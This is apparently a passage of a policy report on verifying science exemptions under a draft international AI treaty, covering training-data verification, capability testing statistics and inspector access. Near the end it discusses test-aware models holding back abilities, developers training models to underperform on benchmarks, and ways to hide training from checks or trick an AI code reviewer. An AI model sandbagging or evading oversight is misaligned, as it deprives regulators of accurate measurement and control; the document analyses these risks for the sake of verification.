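This is a serious gap for a science exemption. LIMO's 197 million tokens would be 0.1 percent of the laboratory's 200 billion. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because nobody knows that training data in advance. It therefore couldn't have verified the main part of ether0's training.

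In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) greatly improved the detection of added data. Their software records every update to the model, along with a hash of the data and a mathematical fingerprint of the parameters before and after. The fingerprint at the end of one update has to match the one at the start of the next, so a developer can't easily insert an extra update. The software repeats a random 1 percent of the updates to check that the declared data and training program produce the recorded result. On a model with 2 billion parameters, this made training at most 19 percent slower.

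If the software checks each update with a probability of 1 percent, then:

chance of catching undeclared data = 1 − 0.99ᵏ

where *k* is the number of updates that used it. LIMO's training took about 190 updates, so a developer who hid the same training inside a chemistry run would have about an 85 percent chance of being caught. With all 800 examples in each update, the developer would need only 15 updates, and the chance would fall to 14 percent, although the model might also learn less. Checking 10 percent of updates would raise it to 79 percent. In theory, an honest run always passes.

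The system works only if the developer can't tamper with the checking program, which runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma protect the program by disguising its code, which they describe as an engineering assumption. A government that wanted to cheat might be able to break this protection. They tested the system only on ordinary language-model training. In reinforcement learning, the system could record which answers the model trained on but probably couldn't show where those answers came from.

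Laboratories may also want to keep their data secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to a dataset and a model and proves that the model was trained on that dataset. An auditor can then ask for the result of any calculation on the data, such as the share that is code. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a way to prove that a model was trained on a specific approved dataset without revealing the dataset's contents. A chemistry agency could approve a dataset for exempt projects.

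Liu and Sharma think proofs of the whole training process are usually too slow. They cite a system that needs just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, and ether0 has 2,400 times as many. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a 2026 paper by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang that they also cite, is more optimistic.

Better verification would let regulators enforce a limit on data, but it can't show that the limit is useful. Even if LIMO's developers had truthfully declared all 800 of their examples, the regulator would still have needed a way to know that those examples would improve the model's answers in science.

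### A list of approved methods

The draft treaty defines "methods" broadly for its list of approved methods in Article IV(5). The term includes model designs, training algorithms, ways of selecting or generating data, and ways of dividing work among chips, but excludes prompting and anything else that doesn't change a model's parameters. Inspectors from the United States and China would check the code at the training site before each run above 10²² FLOP.

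This is the only one of the six criteria that directly addresses method spillover. Scher explains that it could work even if some research stays hidden, because someone who secretly developed a better algorithm on a few chips would then want a large cluster to make full use of it. If inspectors review the code on every large cluster, they have a good chance of finding the algorithm.

However, the list would miss small experiments, which produced most of the innovations that Barnett catalogued. It would also miss familiar methods applied to new data. Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO would almost certainly be on the list, so a developer could use either to improve a model's general reasoning without breaking the rule.

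The delays could affect scientists most, because scientific models often need unusual designs. AlphaFold 2's invariant point attention, for example, would have had to wait for approval. Under Scher's more lenient version of the review, a method passes if it was already known or is irrelevant to frontier AI. A reviewer could start by asking whether the method would run on text. Invariant point attention needs positions in space, so it would pass quickly. A faster way to process long DNA sequences might also work on long documents, so it would need a closer look.

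Inspectors can check the training method fairly directly by reading the code. Liu and Sharma's system could help confirm that the developer used the declared method, because it reruns training updates with the declared program. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that secure records from the chips might show whether a model was trained with reinforcement learning, but that this alone may not be very useful. Ether0 and DeepSeek-R1 both used GRPO, so a regulator who knew only the algorithm could not tell which was the chemistry model.

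### The base model

A simpler rule would exempt a project only if it does not start from a general language model. AlphaFold, UMA, Evo 2 and a typical weather model would pass, while Ether0, LIMO and BioReason would not. The regulator could sort most applications in minutes without first having to define reasoning.

There is good evidence that the choice of starting model matters. Ye and colleagues trained two chat models of the same size, Qwen1.5 and the newer Qwen2.5, on the same 817 mathematics examples. On the 2024 AIME competition, the newer model's score rose from 16.5 to 57.1 percent. The older model reached only 10.0 percent, so it gained at most 10 points. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to the newer model's better pre-training, especially in mathematics and code. On their account, a few hundred examples are enough when a model already has the necessary knowledge and only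 needs to learn to use it. A model trained only on weather maps lacks that knowledge.

An inspector can also check compliance with this rule fairly easily. If a laboratory declares that it started from a public base model, the inspector can compare the declared model's parameters with the published ones. If the laboratory declares that it trained from scratch, the inspector can use Choi and colleagues' method to recalculate the random starting values from the dataset and see whether they match.

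The rule would need two additions to prevent obvious evasion. It should bar exempt projects from using large amounts of general text, because a developer could otherwise train a new general model from scratch on web text. It should also cover any model whose answers are used as training data, as well as the base model, because a developer could train a new model on a general model's answers. Even then, the rule would miss method spillover, since a new training algorithm tested on a small protein model would pass however useful it might be for chatbots.

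The rule would hinder some fields of science more than others. It would have little effect on predicting a protein's shape, because the specialist model ESMFold did much better than a language model trained for the same task. It would hinder chemists more, because it would restrict models like ether0. It would also restrict ChatNT, which answers questions about DNA, and models given further training on clinical notes. A laboratory that wanted a model to read research papers, suggest an experiment and explain its reasons would find it especially hard to comply, because almost all of that work requires general language ability.

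Many of these restrictions would be mistakes if the legal test is whether training raised a model's general abilities, because fine-tuning on biology or chemistry has often lowered them. The regulator could avoid many of them by using the rule only to sort applications. Projects that pass would get a quick exemption unless they introduce a new method, and those that fail would have to provide test results. Weil and colleagues describe exemption processes that could work this way, in which some exemptions are automatic and others are temporary or depend on evidence.

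### Output type and stated purpose

A rule based on output would exempt models that can't produce human language. It is about as easy to apply as the base-model rule and leads to the same decision in most cases, because nearly every scientific model that writes English started from a language model. The two rules differ when a laboratory adapts a language model to produce only protein structures. The base-model rule would send this project for testing, but the output rule would exempt it, even though the model might retain much of what it learned from text.

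Of the facts a developer can declare about a project, its purpose is the easiest to state and the hardest for regulators to check. Even a sincere statement of purpose reveals little about the effects of training, as FutureHouse's chemistry work and DeepSeekMath, a mathematics project, both show. Recording the purpose can still be useful. Scher argues that registering research plans in advance mainly prevents accidental violations and makes it harder for a developer to claim ignorance later.

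An inspector can compare a project's stated purpose with the rest of its plan. If a chemistry project rewards its model for solving programming problems, the laboratory should have to explain why. Testing the model on programming problems would be less suspicious, because a careful laboratory might do this to show that the model had not become more general.

### Five projects

The table applies these criteria to five invented projects:

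- **Weather model:** trained from nothing on temperature and pressure maps, with 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.
- **Protein model:** the same size as the largest ESM3, trained from nothing with 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- **Chemistry model:** a general language model retrained in the same way as ether0, with about 5 × 10²² FLOP.
- **Mathematics model:** a general language model trained only by GRPO on mathematics problems, with 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP.
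- **New algorithm:** a training method that could also work on text, tried on a small protein model with 10²⁰ FLOP.

The base-model rule gives sensible results for the first four projects if projects that fail it are tested rather than banned. The limit on code flags none of the projects. Only the list of approved methods flags the new algorithm, and only if the list applies to small runs, which the draft treaty does not regulate.

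| Criterion | Weather model | Protein model | Chemistry model | Mathematics model | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, under the draft treaty | No approval needed | Banned without a carve-out | Approval needed | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| At most 5 percent code | Passes | Passes | Passes if it uses few scripts | Passes | Passes |
| Output is not human language | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
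| No general language model as base or teacher | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Approved methods, if applied at every size | Passes if its design is standard | Passes if its design is standard | GRPO passes, but new refinements fail | Passes | Fails |
| Stated purpose is scientific | Passes | Passes | Passes | Arguable | Passes |
| Would it advance general capabilities? | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Uncertain, with some losses likely | Probably in this model, but hardly at the frontier | Not in this model, but possibly in others |

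## Measuring a model before and after training

The chemistry laboratory starts from a general language model, so under the base-model rule its project would have to go on to testing. The most direct test is to measure the model's general abilities before and after training it on chemistry. But scores can rise for reasons that have little to do with ability, and most of the work in designing the test is ruling those reasons out.

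### The steps of the test

The regulator chooses the tasks before anyone has seen a result. They should cover reasoning in several subjects, programming, planning and following instructions, and none should resemble the chemistry questions in the training data. This timing matters because a regulator who looks through enough results will usually find a gain somewhere. If each of 20 independent benchmarks has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. A laboratory that chose the tasks afterwards could just as easily find some that showed no change.

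The next step is to measure the base model with good elicitation, meaning prompting, tools or light training that brings out abilities it already has. This is the main protection against mistaking familiarity with the answer format for a gain in ability. When Zouak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to find counterexamples, its score on the MATH-500 competition problems rose from 13 to 65 percent. Much of the rise came from format, because the base model had often ignored the answer template. A careless before-and-after test would have reported a gain of 52 points, but a copy that had only imitated worked counterexamples already scored 55 percent, so the gain over a model that knew the format was about 10 points. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that the base model already answered in the right form, the score rose only from 83 to 88 percent.

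To elicit the base model's abilities, the regulator could put worked examples in the prompt, try several templates and keep the best result, or train a copy on easy questions from an unrelated field until it reliably answers in the right form. The model also needs enough tokens to finish its answers. On a test of recognising true theorems, Zouak and colleagues' base model ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict on 62 percent of the questions. More lenient scoring is a poor substitute for these measures, because Zouak and colleagues found that it substantially inflated the scores of untrained models.

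After the chemistry training, the regulator repeats the test with the same questions, token limit and scoring program. It has to search for the best template again, because training can change which one works. The applicant gets its exemption if the gain is small, so it has an incentive to make the base model look strong and the finished model look weak. The regulator should therefore put at least as much effort into eliciting the finished model's abilities as the base model's.

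If the finished model does better than the base model, a control run can help explain why. The control run uses the same base model, training method and number of steps, but replaces the chemistry questions with questions from another field. If the control model improves as much, the gain came from something the two runs share, such as longer answers or general practice. But a control run can also conceal an advance. Suppose the laboratory mixes 800 long mathematical solutions into its chemistry data. The control run would include them too, so both models would improve and the difference between them would be close to zero, even though the project had raised its model's general abilities. Under a law about whether "research" or "training" advances general capabilities, the comparison with the base model is probably decisive, because it shows whether the model improved, while the comparison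 with the control shows whether chemistry was responsible.

A badly tuned control can produce a false gain. Lee and colleagues reported that a language model learned text better after training on grids of changing cells. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (*Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, 2026) reproduced one of those experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and found a 5.4 percent improvement in perplexity. When they changed only the scale of the random numbers that represent each token at the start of training, the model without the grids improved by 9.0 percent and the two models became indistinguishable, which suggests that the grids had been making up for a poor starting point.

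Last, the regulator applies a threshold that it set before training began. Testing the procedure itself would also help. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model and should find no difference. It adapts earlier work by Kaplan that also used positive controls, which are cases with a known effect that the procedure should detect. LIMO would be a suitable positive control for a science exemption. If the procedure couldn't detect LIMO's improvement, its failure to find one in a chemistry model would be weak evidence that the model hadn't improved.

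### Combining benchmarks into a general score

A regulator with a dozen results may want to reduce them to one number. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, did this to find out whether benchmarks sold as measures of AI safety were really measuring general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks, including mathematics, medical questions, logic and everyday common sense. They put the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting the average score on each and dividing by its standard deviation. A method called principal component analysis then found the weights for which the combined score varied most from model to model:

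general score = *w*₁ × *z*₁ + *w*₂ × *z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂ × *z*₁₂

Each *z* is a model's standardised score on one benchmark and each *w* is that benchmark's weight. The weighted sum, called the first principal component, accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation among the chat models, and 78.3 percent in a separate analysis of 27 base models. It accounts for so much of the variation because models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on the others. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, Llama-3 8B scored 1.10, and the smallest model listed, with half a billion parameters, scored −7.56.

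A single score can miss a large gain in one ability. If the 12 weights were equal, each would be about 0.29. A model that improved by one standard deviation on every benchmark would gain about 3.5, the difference between the two Llama models' scores. A model that improved by one standard deviation on only one benchmark would gain about 0.29, which a regulator might overlook even if that benchmark measured programming.

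Ren and colleagues also calculated how strongly other benchmarks correlate with the general score. MT-Bench, which tests conversation, had a correlation of 0.79, so they concluded that it largely measures general ability. They count anything below 0.4 as low. A regulator could use the same calculation to check whether a supposed chemistry benchmark mostly measures general reasoning. But a high correlation wouldn't show that training on chemistry raises general ability, because larger models with more training tend to be better at both. Measuring that transfer still requires training a model on chemistry and testing its general ability before and after.

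Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, maintains a widely used index of this kind. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind its Epoch Capabilities Index, which can compare models even if they haven't all taken the same tests. It estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, using item-response theory, a technique from educational testing. A common form of the theory is:

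expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e* ^ (−*s* × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *s* sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index covers coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and tasks for AI agents, and its scale is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The choice of index seems to matter little for well-known models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared Epoch's index with a measure built from different benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. Combining so many tests does make the result harder to interpret, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out, and few people could say what a model scoring 140 can do that one scoring 139 can't.

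A scale built on frontier models is poorly suited to small scientific ones. With *s* equal to 1, a one-unit improvement raises a model's score from 50 to 73 percent if it starts at the benchmark's level of difficulty, but only from 1.8 to 4.7 percent if it starts four units below. Benchmarks hard enough for frontier models would therefore barely show an improvement in a small chemistry model, and on a multiple-choice test, the effects of guessing would hide it. Ren and colleagues' score covers much smaller models, but only general language models.

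Both methods also assume that a model's abilities mostly rise and fall together, which does not hold under specialised training. An average would record a loss for the Mistral model that improved in science but got much worse at following instructions, hiding the very gain a regulator would want to know about. A better plan is to choose general tasks on which the base model scores between about 20 and 80 percent, and to set separate thresholds, in percentage points, for the average and for each ability. Using percentage points avoids the problem that weak baselines cause for the Transferability Index.

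### How many questions are enough

GPQA Diamond, the science test in many of these experiments, has only 198 questions. A model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 3.6 points, meaning that its score would typically move by about that much with a different set of similar questions. For the difference between two independent runs, the errors combine:

standard error of the difference = √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 198) = 0.050, or 5 points

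A difference usually counts as statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance 5 percent of the time when nothing has changed. The regulator also wants a good chance of noticing a real gain. For an 80 percent chance, known as 80 percent power, the true gain has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). On GPQA Diamond that is 14 points. To detect a gain of 2 points with the same power, the number of questions in each run has to be:

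2.8² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.02² = 9,800

Few benchmarks are that large, but a regulator could combine several. Testing five abilities with 2,000 questions each could detect a 2-point change in the average score. For any single ability, the smallest detectable change would be about 4.4 points.

The regulator can manage with fewer questions by comparing the two models question by question, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Many questions are easy or hard for both models, and a paired comparison removes that shared variation. Only the questions where one model succeeds and the other fails add noise:

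questions needed ≈ 2.8² × share of questions with a changed result ÷ 0.02²

If the result changes on 20 percent of questions, the regulator needs about 3,900, and if it changes on 10 percent, about 2,000.

Asking each question several times helps too. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this randomness usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does, and that averaging over repeated answers can reveal differences several times smaller. With *k* answers to each question from each model:

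standard error = √((*G* + 2 × *A* ÷ *k*) ÷ number of questions)

*G* measures how much the true gain varies from question to question, and *A* measures the randomness in a single answer. Suppose *G* is 0.04 and *A* is 0.1. With one answer to each of 198 questions, the smallest detectable gain is 9.7 points, and with 32 answers to each it is 4.3. More answers cannot bring it below 4.0, because the remaining noise comes from having only 198 questions. In an example of Miller's, cited in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the smallest detectable gain falls from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

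Two training runs on the same data can produce different models because they start from different random numbers. This hardly matters if the regulator only wants to know whether one finished model is better than its base model, but it matters a lot for a claim that chemistry training caused the gain. If scores vary between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a 2-point effect takes about 16 chemistry runs and 16 control runs, however many questions each model answers. A university group could do this with small models, but not with models that each take hundreds of chips several days to train.

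Published results often ignore much of this. *evalci* (2026) notes that a 2-point gap on a few thousand questions is frequently within the noise. It re-analysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small. As a result, a test meant to have a 5 percent false-alarm rate would have a rate of 24 to 43 percent.

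An applicant for an exemption has to show that any gain is below the regulator's threshold, which is harder than showing no significant gain. A tiny test would almost never find a significant gain, so exempting every project without one would reward laboratories for testing badly. The regulator could instead ask for a confidence interval, which is the range of true gains that fit the data reasonably well. The project passes if the whole interval is below the threshold and fails if the whole interval is above it. If the threshold falls inside the interval, the laboratory has to test the model on more questions. Using a one-sided test, a laboratory whose training had no effect would need about 7,700 unpaired questions for an 80 percent chance of ruling out a gain of 2 points.

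### Published gains from mathematics training

These formulas make it easier to interpret the gains that Zhou and colleagues reported on GPQA Diamond after mathematics training. The table treats each pair of scores as independent runs on 198 questions.

| Training | Before | After | Change | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO, long solutions | 50.0 | 55.1 | +5.1 | 1.0 |
| s1.1, long solutions | 50.0 | 60.6 | +10.6 | 2.1 |
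| s1.1, shortened solutions | 50.0 | 53.5 | +3.5 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | 39.4 | 51.0 | +11.6 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reinforcement learning | 44.4 | 48.5 | +4.1 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, imitation and reinforcement learning | 44.4 | 65.2 | +20.8 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning | 53.0 | 53.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

LIMO answered ten more questions correctly than its base model. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 31 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 5 percentage points to a gain of 15, so this result alone couldn't support either an exemption or a refusal. The gain would be significant in a paired comparison only if there were fewer than about 25 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. That seems unlikely, since LIMO's answers were much longer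 than the base model's.

Only the largest gain in the table remains statistically significant after correcting for the seven comparisons. The gains for s1.1 and Qwen2.5-7B are significant only without that correction.

The evidence is stronger on LogiQA, whose standard test set has 651 questions. LIMO's gain of 7.7 points there is about 3 standard errors. The gap between the versions of s1.1 trained on long and shortened solutions is 14.3 points, or 5.5 standard errors, compared with 1.4 on GPQA. So the evidence that the style of the solutions matters is strong for logic and much weaker for science.

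Two other groups measured gains of about 22 points for LIMO, while Zhou and colleagues measured 5. The difference is about 2.4 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. A standard error covers only the randomness in the questions and answers, so a regulator can't use it to tell whether a token limit or a template has distorted the result.

### How much text a scientific model saves

Regulators can't run any of these tests on a protein or genome model, but they could train it and an untrained model on the same English text and measure how much less text the scientific model needs to reach the same performance.

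Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, developed this measure at OpenAI. They trained some models on English and then on Python code, and others on Python alone. They then asked how much extra Python a new model would have needed to match one that had already learned English:

effective data transferred = data a new model needs for the same loss − data the pre-trained model used

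Suppose a protein model reaches a loss of 3.2 after 1 billion tokens of English, and a new model of the same size reaches the same loss after 1.3 billion. The effective data transferred is 0.3 billion tokens. If the new model needs only 0.9 billion, the figure is −0.1 billion, which means the protein training slowed the model's learning of English.

When the new data was scarce, Hernandez and colleagues found that the results followed a simple formula:

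*D*ₜ = *k* × *D*ᶠ^α × *N*^β

*D*ₜ is the effective data transferred, *D*ᶠ is the amount of new data the pre-trained model received, and *N* is its number of parameters, excluding those that represent tokens and positions. The constant *k* sets the overall amount of transfer, and the exponents α and β show how transfer grows with the amount of new data and the size of the model. The researchers read a smaller α as a sign that the two kinds of data are closer. For English to Python, *k* was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38, with data measured in characters. The formula predicts that a 40-million-parameter model that had learned English and then saw 300,000 characters of Python would save about 140 million characters, roughly 470 times the amount it saw. The measured example in the paper is nearer 1,000 times, so the formula is only a rough guide for a single case.

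The amount transferred also depends on how much new data there is. With plenty of Python, small models pre-trained on English did worse than models trained from scratch, even after far more training. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because the earlier training seems to leave the model less able to absorb new information. A regulator would have to test several amounts of text, since a scientific model could be ahead of a new model after a little English and behind it after a lot. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits results of this kind with a formula that includes a "transfer gap", which is how much of the need for new data would remain even after unlimited pre-training. A large gap between genomes and English would mean that training on more genomes could never help much with English.

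Nobody seems to have published a measurement of effective data transferred from proteins or genomes to human language. Chiang and Lee came closest with their protein-trained model, but they compared scores on English tasks, not the amount of text saved. The two models in *Can linguists better understand DNA?* would suit this test, but the paper uses them to study transfer from human language to DNA.

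Researchers have measured savings from artificial data, and their results disagree. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to match brackets before training it on text. It averaged 62.3 percent on ten language benchmarks after 63 billion tokens of text, while a model without the bracket training averaged 62.0 percent after 84 billion. The bracket training used about 1 percent of the computing and saved at least 21 billion tokens. A control that spent the same number of early steps on ordinary text stayed close to the baseline in most comparisons, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. But most configurations were run only once, and the researchers didn't vary the scale of the initial weights.

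Stern and colleagues did vary it, using both grids and brackets. With the best starting numbers for each model, the artificial data still helped after 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage had disappeared by 1 billion. When the total amount of computing was fixed, combining artificial data with text never produced a lower loss than text alone. The two papers don't directly contradict each other, because Stern and colleagues mainly measured loss while Yamaguchi and colleagues measured benchmark scores, and training on abstract data has previously changed one without changing the other. A regulator who relied on a short test with 100 million tokens of English could still flag a protein model for an advantage that later training would erase.

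For a genome model such as Evo 2, the test could go as follows:

1. Replace the parts that read and write DNA letters with new ones for English tokens, and keep the rest of the model.
2. Prepare several new models of the same size with different starting numbers, and tune the training of each as carefully as that of the genome model.
3. Make another copy of the genome model and shuffle its parameters, as in the stack experiment.
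4. Train all of them on the same English, and record their losses after 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens.
5. Find how much text the best new model needs to match the genome model, then fine-tune both and compare them on reasoning tasks.

The shuffled copy deals with the problem Stern and colleagues found. If it learns English as fast as the genome model, the advantage comes from the size of the numbers, not from genomes. The laboratory should also remove any English from the scientific data, since protein databases often contain written descriptions. Hernandez and colleagues worried about traces of Python in their English text, so they added a known amount of Python to check that the traces didn't explain their results.

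Training the 40-billion-parameter Evo 2 on 10 billion tokens takes 6 × 40 billion × 10 billion, or 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is about a thousandth of what its original training took, though each new model requires the same amount again. The same arithmetic suggests a threshold: the regulator could worry when the computing saved on text approaches the computing spent on science. If all of Evo 2's training on genomes saved a developer 10 billion tokens of text, it would save only about a thousandth of the computing it used, and nobody would use genomes to get around limits on general models. This threshold wouldn't suit an artificial task that takes little computing, because training on it could save many times the computing it used.

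This test doesn't suit AlphaFold or UMA, and no test of a finished model can detect method spillover.

### What a test can miss

Solving a problem proves that a model can solve it, but failing doesn't prove that it can't, because a better prompt, more attempts or a little more training might have been enough. Scher, citing a 2024 paper by Barnett and Thiergart on what AI evaluations can and cannot do, concludes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities.

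Poor elicitation distorts a before-and-after comparison less than a test against an absolute limit, because it affects both measurements. If the regulator misses 10 points of ability in both the base model and the finished one, the difference is still correct. The comparison can mislead when elicitation works better on one model than the other. Suppose chemistry training raises a model's true score on planning problems from 40 to 50 percent, but also makes it answer every question with a molecule. The regulator might measure 40 before and 15 after, and record a large loss. Ether0 could be a case like this.

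Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. Scher wrote in June 2026 that the field lacks evaluation techniques that are "robust to increasingly test-aware AI models", citing documents Anthropic and Meta published that year about their own models. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than in ordinary use, and might hold back an ability. This is mainly a concern with frontier models. A small chemistry model is much less likely to hold back on its own, but a dishonest laboratory could train one to do badly on questions that look like GPQA. Using private questions and tasks that resemble ordinary users' requests would make that harder.

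Later training can bring out abilities that did not show up in testing. LIMO's base model improved in science after training on only 800 mathematics examples, and a finished chemistry model that scored no better than its base might also improve with little further training. The benefit of the stack task also appeared only after fine-tuning.

The regulator could address part of this problem by giving the base model and the finished chemistry model the same short course of general training, perhaps LIMO's 800 examples, and testing both again. This would repair superficial damage to the chemistry model, such as the habit of answering with molecules, and show whether it now learns general skills more easily than the base model. It would also show how much work it would take to turn the chemistry model back into a general one, which matters under a law that covers systems someone "can easily"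 modify. The extra training takes little compute, but the comparison tests only one kind of later training, and someone may find a better one the year after the exemption.

### Testing as a first screen

Scher accepts these limits but still includes evaluations among the ways to enforce research restrictions, reasoning that test results can "only indicate a need for further investigation". The regulator doesn't need proof from the first test if a positive result leads to a closer look rather than an automatic refusal.

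Testing in stages can greatly reduce the number of projects restricted by mistake. Of the 1,000 projects imagined earlier, 20 would advance general capabilities. A first test with 80 percent power and a 5 percent false alarm rate would flag 16 of those 20 and 49 of the harmless projects. If the regulator refused all 65, three quarters of the refusals would be mistakes. It could instead give those 65 a second test with new questions and control runs. If that test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would flag about 13 of the harmful projects and 2 of the harmless ones. Refusing only the projects flagged twice would cut wrong restrictions from 49 to about 2, but raise wrong exemptions from 4 to about 7.

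Someone who thinks a wrong exemption is far worse than a wrong restriction would dislike that trade-off. The regulator could respond by making the first test more sensitive, since a false alarm now delays a laboratory's project instead of ending it. The two tests' errors may also not be independent. If a model learned to do badly on anything that looks like an exam, its low scores would let it pass the first test, and it would never reach the second.

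A large gain over a well-elicited base model, on new questions and in the right format, is strong evidence that the training raised the model's abilities in ordinary use. Finding no gain is much weaker evidence that it didn't, and it becomes weaker still as elicitation methods improve. Regulators could therefore grant temporary exemptions and have a saved copy of each model retested when better methods appear. That would work for a model that stays on the laboratory's own computers. If the laboratory has published the parameters, a later test could show that the exemption was a mistake, but the regulator couldn't take the model back.

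## What inspectors would need to see

An inspector comparing a model before and after training needs both copies and enough computing power to ask each thousands of questions. Most laboratories could agree to that. Finding a new training method that would work in a chatbot too, or 800 mathematics solutions in a large chemistry dataset, would also require code, data and records that laboratories normally keep private.

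### Access to a declared project

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for enforcing restrictions on AI research. Some, such as sting operations and monitoring chip factories, are barely relevant to a laboratory that has openly applied for a science exemption. The table covers the kinds of access that are relevant.

| What the inspector sees | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Research plan, registered in advance | Base model, teacher models and planned methods | Could start now |
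| Training code | New methods, or rewards unrelated to the stated purpose | Review tools exist but need adapting |
| Training data | Program code, general text or long worked solutions | Inspectors can read it now, but proving that the laboratory used nothing else needs development |
| Intermediate copies of the model | Whether the declared data and code produced the finished model | Tested on small models, and unsuited to reinforcement learning |
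| Compute logs | Chip time that the declared runs don't explain | Ordinary logs exist, but tamper-resistant ones need development |
| Base model and finished model | Changes in general abilities | Possible now, with the limits of any test |
| Staff interviews | Undeclared experiments and inconsistent accounts | Could start now |
| Results before publication | Methods that might help general models | Has precedents, but would be new to most computer science |

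Registering a plan is the least intrusive of these. US universities already review plans for research on human subjects, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews plans for clinical trials. Scher thinks automated review of AI projects could be much faster than either.

For code, Scher proposes that an AI system screen everything a high-risk organisation writes, including its experiment logs, and report only what bears on compliance. It might report that a program contains a new training algorithm without showing the program to a human inspector. The inspector would still need to know that the screening happened every time and that nobody had tricked the AI reviewer. A good reviewer would probably have flagged ether0's method of keeping a store of useful problems, but a person would then have had to decide whether the method mattered to general models.

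Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may interview a facility's staff and examine its records, a precedent for AI inspections. An AI inspector could ask a chemist and an engineer separately why a chemistry model was rewarded for solving programming problems, then compare their answers with the meeting notes. Scher also suggests that five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no restricted research is under way. This would be cheap, but Scher expects it to fail against a highly competent adversary, and a small laboratory may not have five divisions.

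Inspectors could also work at a laboratory permanently, as they have at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. That might suit a company that used to build frontier models, but it would be excessive for a group of chemists.

None of this access lets the regulator determine how a project will affect general capabilities. Scher deliberately leaves open which research an agreement should restrict, and concedes that the field lacks a strong basis for predicting a model's abilities from what went into it.

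### Checking a run against its declaration

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break verification down into four claims that an inspector has to confirm:

1. The declared data and code produced the declared models and outputs.
2. The models, data and code have the properties that the rule requires.
3. The declared work accounts for all the use of known data centres.
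4. Nobody is using hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

Anyone trying to cheat will fake the easiest claim, so the check is only as reliable as its weakest part. For a laboratory that has applied openly, the first three claims matter most.

To check the first claim, the inspector could repeat part of the run on a small cluster that both sides trust. For the second, the inspector runs the agreed tests on the model, now knowing that it's the right one. The third is a matter of accounting:

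unexplained chip-hours = available chip-hours − chip-hours in declared runs − idle chip-hours

Power meters can provide a separate estimate of how hard the chips worked, in case the laboratory has altered its logs.

Suppose a laboratory has 512 H100s for 30 days, which makes 368,640 chip-hours, and the inspector can account for 99 percent of them. The remaining 3,686 chip-hours could supply about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP at 40 percent of the chips' full speed. That is below the approval threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, so the laboratory couldn't have hidden a run that needed approval. But LIMO's fine-tuning would take only about 27 chip-hours at that speed, so the laboratory could have hidden more than a hundred runs of that size.

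Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that uses thousands of chips for several months, and they exclude small models, which they describe as typically narrow in purpose. Two thousand chips running for two months provide about 120,000 chip-days, while the last stage of ether0's training took 1,536. They also think an inspector could verify a rule covering 90 percent of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it, so the small additions that worry a regulator may go undetected.

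Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence. Three rely on equipment: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three (whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence) could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that people could get around the equipment until it is developed much further. Interviews don't depend on the size of a training run, but a small project has fewer people who might notice a false declaration and report it.

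### What the European Union can demand

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, has had the power to inspect them since 2 August 2026. *Article 92* (European Commission) lets it evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the developer's answers to its questions aren't enough. The office must first consult a board of member states. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

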